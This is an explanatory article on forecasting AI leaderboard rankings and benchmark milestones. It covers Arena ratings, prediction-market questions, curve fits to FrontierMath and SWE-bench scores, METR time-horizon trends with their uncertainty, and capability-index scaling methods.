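# Forecasting AI benchmark leaderboard rankings and milestones from current trends

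## What a leaderboard forecast predicts

Forecasting AI leaderboards means assigning probabilities to the future results of public tests of AI models. People forecast which company's model will rank first on a given day, whether any model will have passed a given score by then, and when models will first match human experts at some kind of work. Each test, or *benchmark*, is a fixed or regularly renewed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by their score or rating on a benchmark. Leaderboards change every few days, so a forecast has to specify a *snapshot*, the state of the leaderboard at a particular moment.

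Some leaderboards list task scores. Every model attempts the same problems, and its score is typically the share it gets right. *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists the Google model of that name at 31% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The best score so far is 95%. Each of these scores can be understood without knowing how other models did, and neither can exceed 100%.

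Other leaderboards rank models by human preference. On the Text Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The operator uses the votes to estimate a *rating* for each model, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other. The operator is now called Arena, but older sources call it LMSYS, Chatbot Arena or LMArena. The snapshot that Arena (2026) published on 18 November 2026 used 9,191,536 votes and covered 422 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1,526. A rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings, and no rating corresponds to a perfect score.

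The two kinds of table can have different leaders at the same time, so a question about which company has the best model needs to specify the table. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon in mid-November 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many task benchmarks. When Fable 5.2 entered the Text Arena a few days later, it came seventh, 24 points behind Carbon, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly reprint of Arena's tables by the Chinese news site IT之家. Fable 5.2 was first on Arena's separate table for web development.

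### The example question

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, names the leaderboard in its question *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), which opened on 14 November 2025 and concerns the Text Arena on 13 November 2026. Its *resolution rule*, the written rule for settling a forecasting question, uses the ranks shown on the Text Arena site at about 5 pm Eastern Time that day and breaks ties between organisations by the higher score. When the question opened, Google led with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a score of 1,452. By 19 January 2026, Good Judgment Open's forecasters together gave Google a 41% chance of ranking first, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13%, any Chinese organisation 10% and everyone else 2%.

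The question is about an organisation, which makes it easier than a question about a model. In Arena's snapshot of 18 November 2026, Google's models held the first three places. Gemini 4 Carbon led the next Google model by only 5 points but led the best model from any other company by 15, so "Google is first" was a much safer statement than "Gemini 4 Carbon is first".

### Rank, threshold and milestone

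Nearly all leaderboard forecasts predict one of three targets. Let $S_i(t)$ be the score or rating of model $i$ in the snapshot at time $t$, and let $K$ be the set of one company's models.

A *rank* forecast concerns who is on top at a stated time $T$. Leaving ties aside, the event is

$$R_K(T)=\Big\{\max_{i\in K} S_i(T) \;>\; \max_{j\notin K} S_j(T)\Big\}.$$

For a single model, $K$ has one member. The Good Judgment Open question asks for the probability of this event for each organisation, with $T$ set to 5 pm on 13 November 2026.

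A *threshold* forecast predicts whether any model will reach a given score by a deadline $T$, regardless of which model does it. Let the *frontier score* $F(t)$ be the best score any model has reached up to time $t$, and let the threshold $c$ be a score the forecaster fixes in advance. The forecast event is then $\{F(T)\ge c\}$. An example is "Some model will have scored at least 97% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2026."

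A *milestone* is a date: the first moment at which a stated condition holds,

$$\tau=\min\{t:\text{the condition holds at }t\}.$$

If the condition is that the frontier score has reached $c$, the milestone and the threshold describe the same event, because $\tau\le T$ exactly when $F(T)\ge c$. The probabilities of reaching $c$ by each date therefore give the whole distribution of the milestone date. For instance, a median date of 2030 means a 50% chance that $F$ reaches $c$ by 2030.

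Many milestones are defined less precisely than a score, and their wording can move the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

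### First on the day, or first by the day

Two questions that look alike in a headline ask for different events. "Google is first on 31 December" is $R_K(T)$. "Google is first at some time before 31 December" is the union of all the moments in a window that starts at $t_0$:

$$B_K(T)=\bigcup_{t_0\le t\le T} R_K(t).$$

A company that leads at the end of the window has also led at some time during it, so leading at some time is at least as probable as leading at the end. The gap can be large. Suppose a company has an 11% chance of leading at the end of each of six months, and the months are independent. Its chance of leading at the end of the sixth month is 11%, but its chance of leading at the end of at least one month is $1-0.89^6$, or about 50%. Real months are not independent, because a company that leads in one is likely to lead in the next, and this lowers the 50% figure.

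Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, offer both versions. For its market on the day itself, the exchange Polymarket checks the table at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, according to the rule reproduced in Struct's *Will Amazon have the best AI model at the end of December*. For the other version Polymarket accepts first place at any time up to the last minute of that day, and a tie for first is enough, as Struct's *Will Z.ai have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026* records. (That rule fixes the end of the window and leaves its start unstated, which matters for a company that led in January.)

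Prices from June 2026 show how much the two can differ. The "any time" column comes from a market on the exchange Kalshi, as copied in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*. The other column shows prices from four days later, from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.

| Company | First at any time before 1 January 2027 | First on 31 December 2026 |
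|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 51% | 11% |
| Meta | 28% | 1% |
| xAI | 23% | 2.5% |

The sizes of these gaps are not very reliable, because the markets ran on different exchanges under different rules and traders had put only about $11,600 in total through the Polymarket one. The direction of the gaps follows from logic, regardless of the prices.

The probabilities of $R_K(T)$ over all companies add up to 100%, because only one company can be first on the day. The probabilities of $B_K(T)$ add up to the expected number of different companies that hold first place at some point during the window. In mid-May 2026, the fourteen prices in Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* added up to 250%, or 2.5 companies if the prices are taken at face value. They probably shouldn't be, since Alibaba was priced at 9% although nobody had traded it.

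### Scores that only rise and ranks that fall

The frontier score is a running maximum. If a new model does worse than the record, the record stays; if it does better, the record moves up. So long as the test stays fixed, $F(t)$ can only rise or stand still, which is why a crossed threshold stays crossed. (Benchmark makers do revise their tests, and scores from two versions are not directly comparable.)

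Preference tables need more care because a model's rating can drift even if the model doesn't change. Arena, for example, re-estimates its ratings as votes come in. Gemini 4 Argon, the Google model in second place, went from 1,522 to 1,521 to 1,520 across three readings in November 2026. The top rating in the current table can also fall, so anyone writing a threshold question about the Text Arena has to specify whether it refers to the highest rating ever published or the highest on the day.

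Ranks have no such floor, because new models can push a model down the list even if its rating stays the same. A fall in rank is therefore not evidence that a model has got worse. In the week of 9–15 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eighth with a rating of 1,501. A week later its rating was unchanged, but it ranked tenth because two new models had entered above it. Over a year, a model can fall much further. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 models on Epoch AI's combined capability index when Google released it in November 2025, and Epoch AI now lists it 55th of 240. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader when the Good Judgment Open question opened, was 91st in the Text Arena by 18 November 2026.

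Leads have also become shorter. On the same capability index, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. A question about rankings a year ahead is therefore mostly about models the public has not seen. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records thirteen additions to the Text Arena in September 2026, the last of which was Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

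### How the example came out

Google led when the question opened and when it closed, but not throughout. On 5 February 2026 it was still first, with Gemini 3 Pro at 1,487. Anthropic had overtaken it by March. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) reports that the Claude Opus 4.6 models "remained on top" that month. Anthropic was still first on 8 April, in the ranking that MUFG reprinted as *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), and again at the start of August, when IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first at 1,509.

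The table for the week that contains 13 November comes from IT之家:

| Place | Model | Company | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,526 ± 10 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,522 ± 5 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 |

Under the resolution rule, the answer is Google, but this is an inference from the weekly table and the written rule, not Good Judgment Open's announced result. The answer would be the same if Carbon had joined the table only after the Friday reading, because Argon ranked above every rival, or if Meta had tied on rank, because the higher score breaks the tie. Google still led after the question closed. In the week of 23–29 November, IT之家 listed Carbon first, at 1,527, and Argon second.

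Anthropic's year shows how the choice of event can change the answer to a forecasting question. In January, the forecasters gave Anthropic a 13% chance of being first on 13 November, and it was not first that day. If the question had been whether Anthropic would be first at any time before 13 November, it would have resolved as yes within weeks.

### Who uses these forecasts, and where they come from

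Safety planners want advance warning. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie their plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and urge the laboratories to track how much of their own research AI systems now do. Planners also read surveys that collect milestone dates from researchers. Companies that buy AI are interested too. The drug maker Roche sponsored a sister question on Good Judgment Open, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), about the Text Arena on 29 May 2026.

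Some traders may bet on information the public doesn't have. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. The suspected insider trading is unproven, but if it happened, a market price can contain information that no public trend does.

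Forecasts come from human judgement, simulations and fitted trends. The 41% for Google in January came from human forecasters, who each weighed whatever seemed relevant (release rumours, past leads, the size of the gap), and the site combined their numbers. This method works for any question people can put into words, but nobody can inspect the reasoning behind the combined figure.

A forecaster can make the reasoning explicit with a simulation. They specify how often each company releases a model and how far a new model tends to score above or below the current best, then simulate the year thousands of times. If Google is on top on 13 November in 4,100 of 10,000 runs, the forecast is 41%. The same runs also give the chance that Google is first at some point in the year. Both estimates depend on the release rates and score differences the forecaster assumed.

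A trend forecast extends a curve fitted to past scores. The top ratings in the Text Arena were 1,452 in November 2025, 1,487 in February, 1,509 at the start of August and 1,526 in mid-November 2026, a gain of 74 points in a year, though Arena changed which votes it counts in May. Nearly half of the gain came in the first three months. A line through these points gives a rough estimate of the top rating next spring, but it doesn't show which company will hold it. A rank forecast would need a separate line for each company, with error bands that reflect the real uncertainty. A single curve through the top scores is enough for a first forecast of whether and when the top score will cross a threshold.

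## Projecting the date a score threshold is crossed

The projected crossing date is the day on which the curve fitted to past frontier scores reaches the threshold. Getting from the scores to the date takes four premises:

1. The scale stays constant, so that 60% next year means what 60% means now.
2. The fitted curve has the right shape.
3. The rate of progress during the fitted period continues.
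4. The next models come from the same process as the past ones, with similar training methods and test conditions.

Using only the scores, a forecaster can test how much the projected date depends on the curve's shape and on the rate of improvement. They can fit several types of curve to the same scores to test the shape, then refit one type to scores from different periods to test the rate.

### Lines, logistic curves and exponentials

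A straight line, $F(t)=a+bt$, adds the same number of points every month and reaches the threshold $c$ at $t^*=(c-a)/b$. It is a fair approximation in the middle of the scale but fails near the top, because it continues past 100%.

A logistic curve stays between 0 and 100%. It rises slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near the top. It becomes a straight line if the forecaster converts each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the share solved divided by the share unsolved:

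$$\log\frac{F(t)}{1-F(t)}=\alpha+\beta t.$$

We can expect this shape because many tests have a few very easy problems, a few very hard ones and many of medium difficulty. If the models' ability rises steadily, the score climbs quickly as they become able to solve the medium problems, then slows when only the hardest remain. Statisticians call the conversion into log-odds a *link function* because it links a bounded score to an unbounded quantity such as ability. The logistic curve is the inverse link, which converts ability back into a score.

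An exponential multiplies by the same factor in every period. If a quantity stands at $H_0$ on date $t_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, it reaches $c$ on the date

$$t^*=t_0+d\,\log_2\frac{c}{H_0}.$$

An exponential curve suits quantities without an upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, but not percentages. In *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blogger objects to such a curve drawn through scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because it rises above 100%.

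### FrontierMath Tier 4 by hand

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. A forecaster in May could have calculated a projection for September by hand.

The straight line gains 43 points in ten months, or 4.3 a month. Four more months add 17 points, which gives about 65%. For the logistic, the log-odds go from −2.94 to −0.08, a rise of 0.286 a month, so the September projection is

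$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-0.08+4\times 0.286)}}\approx 74\%.$$

The same logistic reaches 90% about eight months after May, near January 2027. The line gets there around March.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The logistic curve had projected that score for June 2027, nine months later. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026, so some of the gap may come from the corrections rather than from faster model progress.

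Chance in the May score is not enough to explain the miss. If the 50 problems count as a random sample, a score of 48% has a standard error of about 7 points. A May score of 55% would have raised the logistic's September projection to 81%, and a score of 62% would have raised it to 87%. If the scores are taken at face value, the log-odds rose more than three times as fast between May and September as before May. Either progress sped up, or the correction made a high score easier to reach, or both.

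Two scores can't test the shape of the curve, because a line and a logistic each have two free parameters and pass exactly through any two points. The two curves' forecasts already differed by 9 points four months out. A third score would have shown which had been closer so far, though the FrontierMath result is a reason not to trust either for long.

### Where the score stops rising

A logistic that levels off at 100% assumes that every problem is solvable. Many tests contain faulty problems, with wrong answers or with checks that reject correct work, and then the ceiling $L$ is lower. The forecaster replaces $1-F$ with $L-F$ in the formula for the log-odds:

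$$\log\frac{F(t)}{L-F(t)}=\alpha+\beta t.$$

The ceiling $L$ is hard to estimate, for example on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real Python projects. Looking back at 2025, Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model it had run, and cited analyses estimating that 5 to 10% were faulty. An audit by OpenAI in February 2026 found more faulty problems than that. The 87% is closer to a lower bound on $L$ than to an estimate of it, because some of the unsolved problems may just be hard.

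The top score on this test was 71.7% at the end of 2024 and 80.9% a year later. Fitting a logistic to those two numbers under three assumed ceilings gives these waiting times, counted from the end of 2025:

| Assumed ceiling | Time to reach 85% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 18 months |
| 95% | 8 months | 22 months |
| 87% | 13 months | never |

The ceiling hardly matters for a threshold well below it, but can matter more than anything else in the forecast for a threshold close to it. It is also hard to estimate from past scores until they start to flatten. Forecasters face this problem frequently because, according to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

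### Which models to include

A threshold question is about the record score, so it makes sense to fit the curve only to models that set a record when they came out. Including every model would add small, cheap ones not built to break records, and the curve would then describe the typical release.

Restricting the data to record-setting models has drawbacks. Few models set records, so a single one can change the slope of the curve. A model that scores above its true ability by luck is also more likely to set a record. And a year with many releases can look like a year of fast progress even if companies have only spread the same gains over more models.

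Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such choices matter by preparing each series in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score on each day, and a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next, which keeps more frequent releases from counting as progress. The broad conclusions held in all four, which suggests that for these data the choice of models matters less than the choice of curve.

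### METR's time horizon

The most disputed trend in the field concerns task length. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, timed skilled professionals on software tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

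METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the calculation. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits the chance of success as

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%. This logistic curve runs over task length, for one model at a time. The trend over calendar time is a second fit, a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons by release date, which amounts to an exponential in the horizons themselves.

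In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time depends on where the fitted period starts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. A horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes, is three times as long, and $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ doublings away. Multiplying by each doubling time gives a date:

| Models fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | 16 hours reached |
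|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | about 1 October 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | mid-June 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | mid-April 2026 |

All three rates describe one data set, yet the dates span five and a half months. (For the models before 2023, METR carried over estimates from its earlier task suite.)

Projecting from one model is cruder than using the fitted line, because any error in that model's estimate shifts the projected date. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At 89 days per doubling, that range alone puts the crossing date anywhere from late December 2025 to early July 2026. A line fitted to all the frontier models averages out some of this error.

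On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours" and posted a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR plots models by release date, and Anthropic had announced this one in April, so the crossing came close to the date given by the fastest of the three projections. A forecast based on the rate since 2019 would have been about half a year late. The recent rate did better here, but this is only one crossing, and because METR's figure is a lower bound, it doesn't show what the rate was by then.

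### Intervals for a crossing date

A single projected date doesn't show how uncertain it may be. Forecasters usually estimate this uncertainty with the *bootstrap*, which simulates how the date would vary if the suite contained a different sample of tasks. The forecaster draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the real suite, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. They re-estimate every model's horizon on the resampled suite, refit the trend and solve for the crossing date. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the dates as the interval.

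METR uses this resampling for its own intervals, and gives 107 to 161 days around its estimate of 131 for the doubling time since 2023. Starting from 320 minutes, the trend would then reach 16 hours between about 12 May and 6 August 2026. The late side is longer because a slow trend takes disproportionately more time to cover the same distance. Mythos Preview came out before the interval began. Adding the uncertainty about Opus 4.5 would have widened the interval enough to include April, but the miss also shows that resampling tasks cannot correct for having fitted the wrong period.

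The intervals are wide because there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original suite that take between one and four hours, the range in which most of 2025's frontier progress took place. In the enlarged suite, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though the models came out 15 months apart, so the chart can show a trend over years but not over months. One of the original work's main authors, writing for METR (2026), also thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

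The bootstrap doesn't account for some errors. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit contained an unintended penalty on steep curves, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The logistic curve is another source of error because it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures on those tasks force a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours.

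These large corrections to a horizon have a smaller effect on the projected date. Lowering a horizon by 35% removes 0.62 doublings, which delays the date by about eight weeks at 89 days per doubling. Switching between the 89-day and 196-day doubling times moved the projected date for the 16-hour threshold by more than five months. That difference would be larger for a more distant threshold, while the eight-week delay would stay the same.

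### Exponential, slowing or faster

The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR defends the exponential shape because it fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. It rejects a logistic because it has seen no sign of slowing. The lower half of a logistic looks like an exponential, so when forecasters have data only from that half, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the plateau.

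Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowing had already begun. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizons themselves, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. On the raw scale, models with horizons of seconds or a few minutes barely affect the fit, and the last few models determine it. On the logarithmic scale, a twofold error counts the same for every model. The comparison scores both curves on the raw scale, which favours Ge and colleagues' curve. It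 also uses only errors on the data used for fitting, so it doesn't measure how well either curve forecasts.

Later models have not followed this curve. A logistic reaches half its plateau at the inflection point. In the version of METR's data that Ge and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 138 minutes, so a logistic with its inflection point between them should level off at roughly three to five hours. Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours even after METR corrected its fit in March. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses this miss as a cautionary example. It accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that the flattening won't necessarily come when someone fits a curve to the data.

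Ge and colleagues also have a second model, which stays plausible for longer. It multiplies two parts to get a model's horizon. One is the ability of the base model, and the other is a boost from *reasoning*, which means training models to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each part follows its own logistic curve. The base part reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. Because reasoning took off as base models levelled out, the product looks exponential for a while, then flattens unless a third breakthrough arrives. The projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it. Ge and colleagues offer the model as a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal, although the version for the machine learning conference ICML has the blunter title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

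The main disagreement is over whether to expect a third breakthrough, and the curve can't resolve it. The Astral Codex Ten essay proposes that people who don't understand what drives a trend should by default expect it to last about as long as it already has. If a trend is $n$ years old, this rule puts the chance that it survives another $x$ years at $n/(n+x)$. Taking 2019 as the start gives $n=7$ and a 22% chance of a break within two years.

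The answer depends heavily on which trend the rule is applied to. The essay measures a trend's age from its last change of shape, and METR's data show a change around 2024. For a two-year-old trend with an 89-day doubling time, the rule gives a 50% chance of a break within two years. The rule gives much stronger support for expecting horizons to keep growing than for the growth rate that a short-term forecast needs.

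The evidence that the rate of progress changed is fairly strong. Epoch AI tested eight curve shapes on four measures of ability using a *backtest*, which predicts past results from only the data available at the time. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead, which is a better test for forecasters than how well a curve fits existing data. On three measures, including METR's horizons, the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

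Since Epoch AI worked with the logarithm of the horizon, a steeper line means a faster exponential, not growth that keeps accelerating. Several curves with continuing acceleration did nearly as well, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The speed-up may therefore be strongest where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

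Some forecasters expect the faster rate to be temporary. According to *METR Time Horizons*, growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. At that point, a company can no longer raise its spending on this kind of training much faster than its total spending.

Others expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The usual reason, given in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that a system that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. A commenter on the post replied that people don't work like this, since a developer who can deliver a major feature with little supervision is not necessarily as good as a senior developer at planning a million-line project.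 The data available to Todd didn't settle the question, because Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend and well within its interval.

Mythos Preview looked like better evidence for acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Mythos Preview's jump on a combined capability index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon within two months, which would raise it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours. A reader objected that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued the old linear trend on Anthropic's own version of the index. A one-off gain from training a larger model would explain both. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" is compatible with both 17 and 87 hours.

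*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, shows most clearly how little can be learned about the trend's shape from the horizons alone. It fits four shapes to METR's task results: a straight line in ability over time (an exponential in horizons), two curves that accelerate and one that levels off. All four predict the results about equally well, with the same average squared error of 0.067, but their forecasts differ widely. The three that keep rising eventually cross any threshold, while the one that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month. Someone from METR replied that the data back to 2019 would separate the curves better, but refitting with the older models changed little.

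### Whether the time scale holds up

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which is taken for granted in the argument over shape. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI models and compared the result with the human time. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

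This affects the doubling times, because the models of 2023 and 2024 were mostly in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's 95% intervals, so part of the measured growth in those years came from how ability was converted into human time. They don't dispute the overall trend. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without that conversion, the points nearly coincided with METR's chart.

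They see no reason why the relationship should stay straight for tasks longer than the current ones, which stop at about 30 hours. It could flatten again, in which case horizons would increase sharply without much gain in ability, or it could steepen, in which case horizons would barely increase despite steady gains in ability. A projection to a one-month horizon assumes that neither happens.

New measurements could narrow the dispute, but METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described its task suite as nearly saturated. In August 2026, Mythos Preview was still the last model in the update log for METR's chart, and in October Nguyen and Fithian described the chart as having ended with that model. The second projection by Ge and colleagues diverges from METR's exponential only in July 2026, two months after the last point on the chart.

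## Forecasting through a general capability score

A trend on a single benchmark ends when the benchmark stops or scores reach its maximum. METR's chart stopped in May 2026, and by September scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 were almost at the maximum. Some forecasters get around this by projecting a general measure of ability, which has no upper limit, and then converting the projected value into a score on the benchmark they care about.

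Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wrote the method as two equations. Let $x$ be a model's release date, $z$ its general ability and $y$ its benchmark score. A straight line gives ability from the date, and a logistic curve gives the score from ability:

$$z=cx+d,\qquad y=\sigma(ez+f).$$

They fitted the line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. They fitted the logistic curve to all models because they expected the relationship between ability and score to be the same for weak and strong models.

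Substituting one equation into the other gives $y=\sigma(ecx+ed+f)$, which is again a logistic curve over time. The two-step method therefore keeps the shape of the forecast but gives the forecaster more data for each parameter. A new benchmark may have scores from only three record-setting models, too few to estimate a trend. The forecaster can instead estimate $c$ and $d$ from years of data on general ability, and $e$ and $f$ with help from a dozen weaker models tested on the new benchmark.

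### Two measures of ability

One way to measure general ability is the *first principal component* of a table of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Each model gets a weighted sum of its scores, $z_i=\sum_b w_b\,y_{ib}$, with the weights chosen to spread the models as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since scaling up the weights would otherwise always increase the spread. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on most others, this sum keeps most of the information in the table. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that it accounted for about 80% of the variance in its data.

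A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Researchers normally find one by training a series of increasingly large models. To reduce the cost, Ruan and colleagues fitted an *observational* scaling law to the published scores of existing models, 77 of them according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They described each model by its first three components. Within a family of similarly built models, these components rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a logistic curve converts them into a predicted score on another task. The predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or model size alone.

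Pimpale and colleagues kept only the first component and replaced compute with the release date. A compute-based formula for one model family leaves out the better training methods of the next, so it would underestimate future scores. The release date is a rough proxy for both compute and methods. It is also public, while companies no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models.

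Their other measure of ability was the Arena rating. It can keep rising, whereas the principal component stops once models have saturated all the benchmarks in the table. But ratings are relative, so a projected rating of 1,400 for next January means 1,400 relative to today's models, and the pool and its ratings may have shifted by then.

### The backtest

To find out which route works best, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models that had both an Arena rating and scores on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard 2. The benchmarks cover instruction following, mathematics, science questions and several kinds of reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each of the last three groups from all the groups before it (an *expanding window*).

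They measured the error as the root mean squared error: square the misses, average them and take the square root. An error of 0.10 is roughly a 10-point miss on a 100-point scale. For frontier models the errors were:

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

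Forecasting through general ability cut the error of the date-based forecast by about a quarter with ratings and about a third with the principal component. But ratings made the compute-based forecast much worse (0.197), which is harder to explain, because they should help there too if they are a good intermediate step.

Chance may account for some of that. Each test group had only nine or ten models, and only those on the frontier counted. Pimpale and colleagues skipped any group with no frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. Using six benchmarks helps less than it seems, because the same few models supply the scores on all six. With so little evidence, the 1.3-point difference between the two best routes is too small to show which is better. The backtest also can't show how well the method forecasts a year or more ahead.

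In a second test, Pimpale and colleagues checked the conversion by itself, using all the models and not just the frontier. They gave the logistic curve each model's actual ability, so nothing had to be projected. The error was still 0.068 with the principal component and 0.080 with the Arena rating. The two tests use different sets of models, but this suggests that even with a perfect forecast of general ability, the predicted score on a particular benchmark would typically be off by 7 or 8 points. Release date had the largest error in this test, 0.146, probably because companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

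Pimpale and colleagues used the route from date through ratings for their forecasts, although it had come second, because almost all frontier models have a rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component.

### Low and high elicitation

A benchmark score also depends on the *harness*, the software, tools and limits through which a model runs on the test. Pimpale and colleagues built a simple harness for SWE-bench Verified, with two command shells, a file editor and a cap of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this harness. The best public harness known to use the same model reached 62.2%, partly through methods such as extra computation and prompts written for the benchmark. Work to get the best performance out of a model is called *elicitation*.

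A 29-point gap for one model would obscure most trends, so they made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used only the 17 models they had run through their own harness. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. The low forecast for January 2026 was 54% and the high forecast was 87%. The actual record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. The low forecast reached 90% in January 2028 and the high forecast in March 2026.

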